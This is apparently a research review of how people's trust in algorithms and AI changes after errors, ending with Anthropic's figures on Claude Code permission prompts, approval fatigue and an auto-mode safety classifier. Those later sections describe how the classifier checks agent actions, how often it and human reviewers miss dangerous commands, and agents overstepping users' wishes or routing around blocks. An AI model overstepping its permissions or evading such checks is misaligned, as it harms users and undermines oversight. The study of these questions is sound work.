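If people reject a model partly because they can't step in when it seems wrong, giving them some control should make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people who forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. All of them learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

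The amount of control people had over a model's forecasts made little difference, as long as they had some. In an online version of the study with 816 people, 47% accepted a model they could not change, compared with 71% of those who could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could move them by up to 2. Most people didn't change the forecasts as much as they were allowed to, and those with the 2-percentile limit moved them by an average of 1.3.

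These people chose before they had used the model, so the researchers ran another experiment, with 818 people, to see what happened after feedback. In a first round of ten forecasts, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged and others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only the people who could not make adjustments became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. For the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to make adjustments chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

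Giving participants a little control thus reduced over-correction, but it may also have weakened a useful reaction to errors. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles barely reduces a typical error of 17.5, so participants gained a sense of control without much ability to prevent mistakes. Letting users edit the wording of an email but not the list of recipients might likewise make them more tolerant of an AI agent's mistakes than they should be.

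More control did not bring better forecasts. In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used its forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who could change its forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5. People chose their own method, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. The model's users also had no information that the model lacked. A programmer often has information about her project that her agent lacks, so she would lose more from a tight limit on corrections.

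In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so the wish to intervene isn't specific to machines.

### People who prefer algorithms

People often prefer algorithms until they see them fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, learned that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

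weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The weight people give advice is the fraction of the distance they move toward it. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163, and changes the guess to 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. Participants also gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

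The two lines of research look contradictory mainly because they measure reliance at different times. Logg and colleagues say their results are compatible with the 2015 ones because their participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. They also reused the airline task and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% chose the algorithm's, close to the 65% in the control group of the MBA experiment. The programmer who turns approvals off after a clean run and back on after one failure could be showing appreciation and then aversion.

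People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. In the same experiment, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, so part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement. The response format probably matters too, because people who have to choose which forecaster to bet on can't rely on one slightly less, as they can when weighing advice.

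People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. By the researchers' standard, participants should have adopted the estimate, but they moved their own answers only about a third of the way toward it. Experts moved even less. When 70 American national security professionals made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source, and they ended up less accurate than members of the public who had received the same advice from the algorithm.

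### Whether people forgive machines less

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. But most of their experiments compared the model with the participants themselves, and people may excuse their own errors more easily than anyone else's. One experiment compared the model with another participant instead, which is a fairer test. In that experiment, confidence in the model was 3.30 in the control group and 2.86 among people who had watched only the model. Confidence in the other participant was 3.11 in the control group and 2.79 among people who had watched only that participant.

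Participants lost more confidence in the model than in the other person, but they had also started with more confidence in it. Under the counting rule, a failure lowers all estimates based on the same amount of evidence by the same fraction. If a user's prior is worth ten results, one failure lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.82 and an estimate of 0.60 to 0.55, so the higher estimate falls further even though the user treats both systems alike. Measured from the bottom of the confidence scale, ratings fell by 19% for the model and 15% for the other person. In the MBA experiment, where participants rated themselves instead of another person, they fell by 27% for the model and 14% for the self. These percentages are rough because a five-point rating is not a probability, but they suggest that much of the apparent harshness towards the model was leniency towards oneself. The human forecasters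 also made larger errors, so their ratings arguably should have fallen more.

The perfect automation schema is the expectation that machines should be nearly perfect, and it predicts that trust will fall steeply when a machine errs. In a 2023 online experiment with simulated medical X-rays, reported in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues told participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then became perfect again. People trusted the expert most and the novice least, with the AI in between. Trust fell after the failures and recovered afterwards, and the researchers found no difference in forgiveness between the three. There may have been a difference too small for the experiment to detect, and a label on a screen may not feel much like working with a colleague.

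In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft, Guo (2026) had participants build figures from blocks with guidance from a teammate in the same room. The teammate was either a human-looking robot or a person secretly following a script. In the second round, the teammate gave wrong guidance, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less to begin with, but trust fell further after the human's mistake than after the robot's. By the end, only trust in the robot had returned to its starting level.

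This is the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts, but it fits the idea that the human or machine people trust more at first also loses more trust. People initially placed more trust in the model in the 2015 experiments and in the human in the Delft study. The X-ray results fit this idea less well, because people trusted the expert most at first but forgave all three alike. Participants' willingness to rely on the robot returned to its original level, but they still did not prefer it as a partner, and the gap between robot and human on this measure widened again in the final round.

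### When the human errs and the AI corrects

Two experiments from 2026 seem to show even more clearly that people judge humans more harshly than AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi et al., 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human academic advisor. In some versions, the advisor missed an invalid course choice. Depending on the version, the advisor corrected the error unaided, asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked under an AI that flagged the problem automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but an error still reduced trust in the advisor and willingness to use that advisor again, while trust in the AI stayed about the same.

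Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a medical setting, where 166 people imagined themselves as patients and watched a technician use ultrasound to scan for a blood clot. When the researchers combined these data with the advising data, the human's errors lowered all eight ratings of the human that the studies shared. The errors hardly affected trust in the AI or in the human and AI as a team.

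The AI never made a mistake in either experiment, so neither can show whether people would have forgiven one. When participants saw the AI catch an error that the expert had missed, they trusted it no more than if there had been no error to catch. Most people would consider that catch impressive, but it had even less effect than the successes in the trial-by-trial experiments, which each produced a small gain. Participants saw only one interaction each, and repeated catches might increase their trust. The reverse arrangement, in which an AI errs and a human corrects it, is closer to the programmer's situation.

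### Errors by generative AI

The forecasting models in the early experiments produced a single number. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) instead studied reactions to a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

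Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote instructions for the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. The table compares the average bids with those of someone who starts from a uniform prior, counts every result equally and cares only about the expected payoff.

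| Failures in ten attempts | Bid under the equal count | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.42 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.33 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors reduced reliance, but by less than the equal count implies, and participants certainly did not abandon the tool en masse after a few failures. Low bids alone do not show aversion, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted that they could do it well. If that doubt lowered every chance of success by the same proportion, bids should still have fallen by 40% between one failure and five, but they fell by only 22%. This smaller drop may not be an error, since people who already had experience with such tools could reasonably have given ten demonstrations less weight.

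The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising and make the tool harder to predict. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Easy failures did lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, so here too beliefs changed without a clear change in reliance. Yang and colleagues' picture task gave weak evidence that an aid loses more trust when it fails at something its user can do, but this study found no clear effect of that kind on what people would pay.

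Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failures if the pattern is clear. The pattern was fairly clear in their experiment because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary at the end. An agent's failures are rarely ordered or summarized like that. If the programmer can't tell which tasks her agent is bad at, she can't limit her caution to those tasks.

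### Apologies and explanations

A system that explains its error can regain much of the trust it lost. Han and Ko (2026) ran a three-round experiment with 294 people who received advice from a financial algorithm that made one error. A brief explanation afterwards restored between 79% and 92% of the trust, satisfaction and reliance lost because of the error. The recovery was greater among people who knew more about finance. The experiment had no human advisor for comparison, so it does not show whether an explanation works better or worse for a machine than for a person.

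Whether trust should recover that much depends on what the explanation reveals. If the programmer's agent reports that it deleted her folder because two folders had the same name, she can check the claim and rename one of them, which makes another such failure less likely. If the explanation is merely plausible, it changes neither the chance of another failure nor how closely she should supervise the agent. The explanation also comes from the system that has just failed, so it may be wrong too. If it restores her trust without reducing the risk, she will supervise the agent too little.

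In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and had them choose between pairs of apologies. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake over a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. But when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, they preferred the sympathetic apology, which acknowledged the emotional impact.

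Participants had no clear preference among the apologies when the chatbot had invented a research paper, although they considered this a serious error. Every conversation ended with the chatbot correcting itself, and participants were choosing on behalf of a fictional user. Their choices therefore show which apology people like, but not whether they would check the chatbot's next citation.

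## The same errors in a different order

The programmer's agent deleted her folder on the hundredth task. If it had done so on the first task and then worked well 99 times, she would still have seen 99 successes and one failure. The counting rule ignores order, so its estimate of the success rate is 100/102 in both cases. If she trusts the agent less in one case than in the other, either the order has swayed her or she has reason to think the agent has changed.

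To isolate the effect of order, experimenters show every participant the same successes and failures and change only when the failures come. Their results seem to conflict, with late failures doing more damage in some experiments and early failures in others.

### Six videos in three orders

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm fetched all the parts in two videos, some in two, and none in two. One group saw the failures first and the successes last, another saw the failures in the middle, and a third saw the successes first and the failures last.

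After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had performed in it. After the last video, they played a short memory game, which separated the videos from the final survey, where they rated the robot as a whole. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| When the failures came | Competence, rated after each video | Competence, rated at the end | Trust, rated at the end |
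|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| In the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

The groups judged the individual videos about equally, but people who saw the failures last remembered the robot as much less competent and trusted it less. Each question between videos concerned only the video just seen, so the stable ratings don't mean that trust was stable. Luebbers and colleagues recommend averaging such ratings to counteract the bias. The average is a fairer score for the robot, but it doesn't measure how much a user trusts it now.

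A robot that starts out perfect and ends up fetching nothing looks as if it is breaking down, so participants could reasonably expect another failure and trust it less. But the competence question was about how the robot had performed on the tasks they had watched, which were the same in every group. A breakdown at the end doesn't make the earlier successes any worse, so at least part of the drop looks like a real recency effect.

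The effect also seems to go in only one direction, since late failures lowered people's opinion of the robot but late successes did not raise it. If people simply gave recent events more weight, the robot that finished with two successes should have earned a final rating above its average, but its final rating was 3.44 and its average was 3.46. Suppose a viewer scores the videos 1, 0.5 or 0, starts from 0.5 and gives each new video a weight of 0.2. Her final impression would be 0.61 if the failures came first, 0.52 if they came in the middle and 0.39 if they came last. But the participants rated the robot about the same whether its failures came first or in the middle. These results suggest that recency worked together with negativity bias. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of early failures.

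Order also mattered in a task where people searched a screen for odd circles with help from an agent whose ability varied. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) reports that statistical models predicted trust better when they accounted for the order of events.

### One wrong image out of fourteen

Failing to fetch a table leg is a mild error. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of errors as well as their timing in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to check the work of a simulated image classifier, either as military operators looking for threats or as social media moderators protecting teenagers. Each person saw 14 images and learned the right answer after each one. The classifier made at most one mistake, which was always a false alarm.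 A separate group of 117 people had judged which mistakes were severe.

The mistake came first, last, at a random point or not at all. These four conditions, combined with two settings and two levels of severity, made 16 groups. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table combines the two settings.

| Type of mistake | Mistake first | Mistake last | Mistake at random | No mistake |
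|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Minor mistakes hardly affected trust, no matter when they happened. Trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image. One participant wrote that the classifier had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one."

The evidence that a mistake did more damage because it came late is weaker than the table suggests. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were between the military group that saw a severe mistake at the end and military groups that saw a minor mistake or none. The difference between a severe mistake at the end and one at the beginning was not significant after the correction. It was 0.26 points, or about two standard errors if the groups were equal in size, which is borderline even without the correction. The two columns for people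 who saw no mistake should have matched, but they differed by 0.14. When Freel and colleagues analysed only the people who saw a mistake, timing had a barely significant effect (p = 0.047).

They also conclude that people forgive late, severe mistakes more readily in social media moderation than in the military. But a significant result in one setting and not in the other does not show that the settings differ. When they tested whether the combined effect of timing and severity depended on the setting, they found no sign that it did (p = 0.58).

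Participants' comments suggest two ways of thinking about an early mistake. One person in the social media setting described the classifier as going from a bad tool to a surprisingly good one as correct answers accumulated. Another thought the later correct answers meant nothing, because the mistake showed that the classifier could make substantial errors. Someone who reasons like the second person has little reason to care when the mistake happened.

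Freel and colleagues cite *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2017) as evidence for the opposite pattern, that severe errors do more harm at the start. The fuller account in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018) does not support this. Participants read an interactive story about living with a robot that did ten tasks. In one version, the robot began with three severe errors, such as putting a phone in the toaster, then did four tasks correctly and ended with three trivial errors. Another version swapped the severe and trivial errors.

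The story ended with a kitchen fire. Participants could leave it to Jace, fight it with Jace, fight it themselves, or leave the house with Jace and call the fire brigade. Somewhat more people trusted Jace with the fire when the severe errors had come last, but the difference was not significant. Severity had a clearer effect, and most people refused to trust Jace when it had made severe errors both early and late in the story. With 154 people spread over five versions, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of order. It also didn't compare early failures alone with late failures alone, because Jace failed both early and late in the two versions that differed in order.

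### When early errors do more damage

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two laboratory experiments on how people's reliance on a predictive algorithm changed after a substantial error. Reliance fell substantially and persistently when the error came soon after people started using the algorithm, but fell less, and only temporarily, when it came after long use.

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found a similar difference in the initial drop in reliance. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust ratings fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too.

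A larger drop after an early error is what unbiased counting predicts. Compare a user who has seen one failure in n tasks with a user who has seen none. If both start from a uniform prior, the first user's estimate of the success rate is lower by

gap = 1 / (n + 2)

The gap is 1/4, or 25 percentage points, just after a failure on the second task, and 1/15, or about 7 points, just after a failure on the thirteenth. An unbiased user should therefore react almost four times as strongly to the early failure as to the later one. A drop of 7 points could be too small to detect in an experiment like the one with legal cases.

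The formula does not explain why the early damage lasted longer in *When Algorithms Err*. After 14 tasks, the gap is 1/16 whether the failure came on the second task or the thirteenth, so the formula predicts that both users will be equally wary from then on. If the early error depresses reliance for longer than the late one, people are giving extra weight to their first experiences. Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, reports that some initial experiences can anchor behaviour and lead to temporary over- or under-reliance. It also reports that people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, which may not always be appropriate.

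In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when participants had more control over how they used the predictions. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which summarizes this line of research despite its title, describes this control as the ability to adjust how much one depends on the AI. The finding fits the earlier experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts.

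### Ratings afterwards and behaviour at the time

Late failures did more damage mainly in studies that asked for people's opinions at the end, while early failures did more in studies that tracked what people did along the way. Mesters's *When the AI is wrong* measured both opinions and behavior. In its experiment, 197 people working in a simulated chemical plant estimated how much of an image was orange, saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. The AI was wrong in 10% of trials. People rated it less trustworthy when it erred late than when it erred early, but they gave its advice about the same weight in both cases.

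Mesters had predicted that early errors would do more harm to both advice-taking and the ratings. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, which could explain why their timing had no effect on advice-taking. But the timing did affect the ratings, which it should not have done if hardly anyone had noticed the errors.

Even ratings depend on when people give them. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, asked people about their trust in a robot at regular intervals during each run and again afterward. Trust fell sharply when the robot became unreliable and rose slowly once it performed well again. The rating after the run did not show the trust lost when the robot was unreliable early on.

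The same user can therefore show both patterns. An early failure makes her rely on the system much less at the time, but she has mostly recovered from it by the end. A late failure barely changes what she does, but it is still fresh in her mind when someone asks for her opinion.

| Experiment | What it measured | Which errors did more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Luebbers and colleagues | Ratings at the end | Late |
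| Freel and colleagues | Ratings at the end | Late, if severe (borderline) |
| Rossi and colleagues | One choice at the end of a story | No significant difference |
| Mesters | Ratings and use of advice | Late for ratings, no difference for advice |
| Kahr and colleagues | Ratings and use of advice during the task | Early for advice, both lowered ratings |
| *When Algorithms Err* | Reliance during the task | Early, unless users had more control |

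An unbiased user would end with the same estimate of the system whether 13 successes came before a failure or after it. If early errors look milder at the end because the system has had time to make up for them, the user is giving more weight to later successes, which is itself a recency effect.

Another possible explanation is that the shock of a failure fades with time, even without new evidence. Experimenters could test this by making people wait before the final rating. In the video experiment, the memory game created a short wait, and the late failures still lowered the ratings. But that wait lasted only minutes. A programmer who waits a week before reviewing her agent's permissions may have calmed down by then.

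### When an early failure ends the record

People may also never recover from an early failure because they stop using the system. Suppose the programmer first estimates that her agent succeeds 80% of the time, gives that estimate the weight of five results, and will use the agent only while her estimate is at least 70%. If it fails on the first task, her estimate drops to 4/6, or 67%, and she stops using it. If it succeeds nine times and then fails, her estimate is 13/15, or 87%, and she keeps using it.

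She has counted correctly in both cases. But after the early failure she sees no more results, so her estimate stays at 67% even if the agent succeeds 95% of the time. One in 20 users like her would abandon such an agent after its first task and never find out they were wrong. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a user who trusts a system too much keeps using it and eventually sees it fail. Participants who ignored the improving aid in the colour experiment may likewise have missed the evidence that would have changed their minds.

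Most experiments on timing rule this out by design. Everyone watched all six videos or all 14 images, and people in the legal experiment received advice on every case. That may be one reason their reliance recovered. In *When Algorithms Err*, early errors may have had a lasting effect because people relied on the algorithm less and so paid less attention to its later predictions. If so, finer control may have helped by keeping them engaged. Researchers could test this conjecture by showing people how the algorithm would have performed whenever they chose not to use it. If lack of evidence is the cause, an early error should then do less lasting damage.

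If the programmer turns on approvals after a bad first day, she still sees what the agent proposes and can judge whether it would have worked. That adds to her record of the agent's work, which it wouldn't if she stopped using the agent, and she can relax the approvals when the record justifies it.

### When the latest failure should count for more

Counting every result equally is right only if the system stays the same. If it can break and stay broken, a failure's place in the sequence also helps predict the next result. Suppose a working agent fails on one task in 50 and a broken one fails on half. Before each task, a working agent has a 1% chance of breaking, and a broken one never recovers. A user who knows these rates sees one failure in 14 tasks and uses Bayes' rule to work out the chance that the next task fails.

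| When the one failure came | Chance that the next task fails |
|---|---|
| On the first task | 3% |
| On the fourteenth task | 19% |

If the agent fails early and then succeeds 13 times, it is very unlikely to be broken, and the risk is the same 3% as if it had never failed. If it fails late, there is about a one in three chance that it has broken. Reacting six times as strongly to the late failure is therefore correct for this agent, but would be an over-correction for an agent whose success rate is fixed.

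By the same reasoning, a strong reaction should be brief. If the agent completes five more tasks without trouble, the risk falls below 4%. The programmer could turn approvals on after the deletion, give the agent a few tasks in a copy of her project, and turn approvals off again if the tasks go well and she is satisfied with the explanation for the failure. The chance that the agent broke that afternoon doesn't justify keeping approvals on for months.

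These numbers are invented, and whether they resemble a real system depends on how its failures cluster. A lasting change is more plausible after a recent update, on a new kind of task, or when the system fails again after the user repeats the task. Viewers who watched the robot arm deteriorate had some reason to suspect such a change, while people who checked a single classifier for a few minutes had less reason to think it had broken just before the last image.

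A user who believes a system has improved may also dismiss its old failures too quickly. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people classify shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Better performance alone restored only part of the lost trust. When the AI announced an update to its model, trust rose above its original level, even though the AI was no more accurate than it was for the other groups.

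Even if an update is real, it's hard to justify trusting the system more than before it failed, since the original had also performed well. Participants also got no feedback on the updated AI's answers and could check only those about shapes and animals they already knew. A user who hears that a vendor has fixed her agent is in a similar position until she tests it.

### Taking back control

Few of these experiments measured how much autonomy people gave the AI. Luebbers and colleagues' participants watched videos, and Freel and colleagues' participants said whether they agreed with each label, but neither group could change what the system was allowed to do. In the experiments on advice, the person still made every decision. The kitchen fire scenario comes closer to measuring autonomy, because letting Jace deal with the fire alone means giving up supervision. But it was a single choice about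 a fictional fire.

The most direct evidence comes from people who operated robots and could switch between levels of autonomy. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot unreliable at different points in a run and found that this affected how often and when people switched. According to Luebbers and colleagues, people took control more often as reliability dropped, and slightly more often when the drop came in the middle or later in the run than at the beginning. Later failures may therefore reduce the autonomy people give a robot more than early ones do, but the difference was not statistically significant.

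Trust only partly explained why people took control. In the 2012 experiment, participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. In the 2013 experiment, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people shared control with the robot, independently of trust. Someone using an AI agent might likewise turn on approvals because of a warning, even if she trusted the agent as much as before.

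Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues searched data from an existing robot experiment for signs of falling trust, so that researchers would not have to interrupt people with surveys. Two measures seemed promising: the number of warnings before a person lowered the robot's autonomy, and the time between the latest warning and that decision. Both fit the ratings people gave after the run.

Developers could collect similar data from coding agents by recording how many failures a user sees before turning on approvals and how soon she does it. They would also need to record when she turns approvals off again, because a user who restricts her agent after a late failure and lifts the restriction the next day has reacted very differently from one who keeps it for a year, even if both gave the agent the same trust rating on the day it failed.

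## Coding agents and the habit of approving

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published figures on how often users turn off approvals, how often they interrupt the agent, and how often people notice a dangerous request. Claude Code's users set its permissions themselves, unlike the participants in most of the laboratory experiments.

### How an agent asks, and how users stop it asking

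In manual mode, the default for most individual users until August 2026, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

A user can stop the permission prompts by writing an allow-rule, which names a kind of command the agent may always run. A narrow rule might cover only a tool that formats code, but a rule that covers Python permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. The user can also skip all permission checks with a single setting. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, is safer, but a sandbox takes effort to set up and gets in the way when a task needs the internet.

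Many users choose the broad options. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed Python or a similar language, so nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent close to full autonomy. Some of them probably thought they were granting less. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks bypassed.

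In auto mode, a classifier approves actions instead of the user. The classifier is a second AI model that judges whether an action is safe. The agent can read files and edit the project without the classifier's approval, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, need it. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

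When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule gives more weight to a recent run of blocks than to blocks scattered through the session.

### What experienced users do

People who have used Claude Code for longer give it more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

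Anthropic's researchers conclude that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how well people supervise. The researchers had an AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A programmer could interrupt twice as often and still miss the command that deletes her folder. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

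The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that individual users became more trusting either. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, and people who were disappointed with the agent early on may have quit long before their 750th session. Some new users may also have kept manual approval on only because it was the default. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out how much each person changes.

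Data from Anthropic's staff fit calibrated reliance better. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent really improved that much, less intervention was reasonable.

Complex tasks seem to get less human attention than simple ones. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. These figures are estimates by an AI model, which tended to report human involvement where there was none. The gap is partly practical, because nobody can approve thousands of steps one at a time, but the agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task.

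### One dangerous command

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a job, which shows that they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

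Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a harmful command. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

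Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

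Developers working on their own projects have more to lose than the testers did, so they may reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they rejected three times that share, they would still approve about six in ten.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of this decline may be because people who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the later results.

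Anthropic used these results to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October the company announced that most of its other apps would follow. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it said in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The experiment also compared the classifier only with the existing prompts, so it didn't test whether people would do better with fewer or clearer ones.

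The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on systems where mistakes do serious damage.

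Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier account of the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and both documents recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

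### Earned trust, habituation and rare targets

People might approve a dangerous command because the agent has earned their trust, because they have stopped responding to a familiar prompt, or because they rarely see a dangerous command and so fail to spot one. These explanations predict different reactions to a failure.

Once an agent has earned a programmer's trust, it can be sensible for her to stop reading its commands. Suppose that reading a command takes ten seconds and one in 2,000 is dangerous. She would then read for about five and a half hours to find each dangerous command. That time is well spent if the agent can reach her company's customer database, but not if the worst likely outcome is a lost file that she can restore from a backup. If she has decided not to read the prompts, she gains nothing by leaving them on. She still has to click, and the log will show that a person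 approved each command, even though she did so without reading it.

Earned trust may explain the testers' decline in attention, depending on how experienced they were. Under the counting rule with a uniform prior, a newcomer's estimate of the danger falls from 1 in 12 after ten clean prompts to 1 in 52 after 50. But if a tester had already seen 2,000 clean prompts before the study, another 50 would lower the estimate only from 1 in 2,002 to 1 in 2,052. If an experienced user's attention drops steeply within a single session, something other than earned trust must explain it.

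Habituation is a weakening response to something that repeats. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. People paid less attention to security warnings as the week went on, but their attention recovered at least partly between workdays. The paper also reports a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings shown when people install phone apps. Users heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. New evidence about the danger can't explain that difference, since only the appearance varied.

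Claude Code's prompts to approve commands repeat the same form, while each plan is a new text about the user's own project. Habituation could therefore explain why users push back on plans but accept almost every command.

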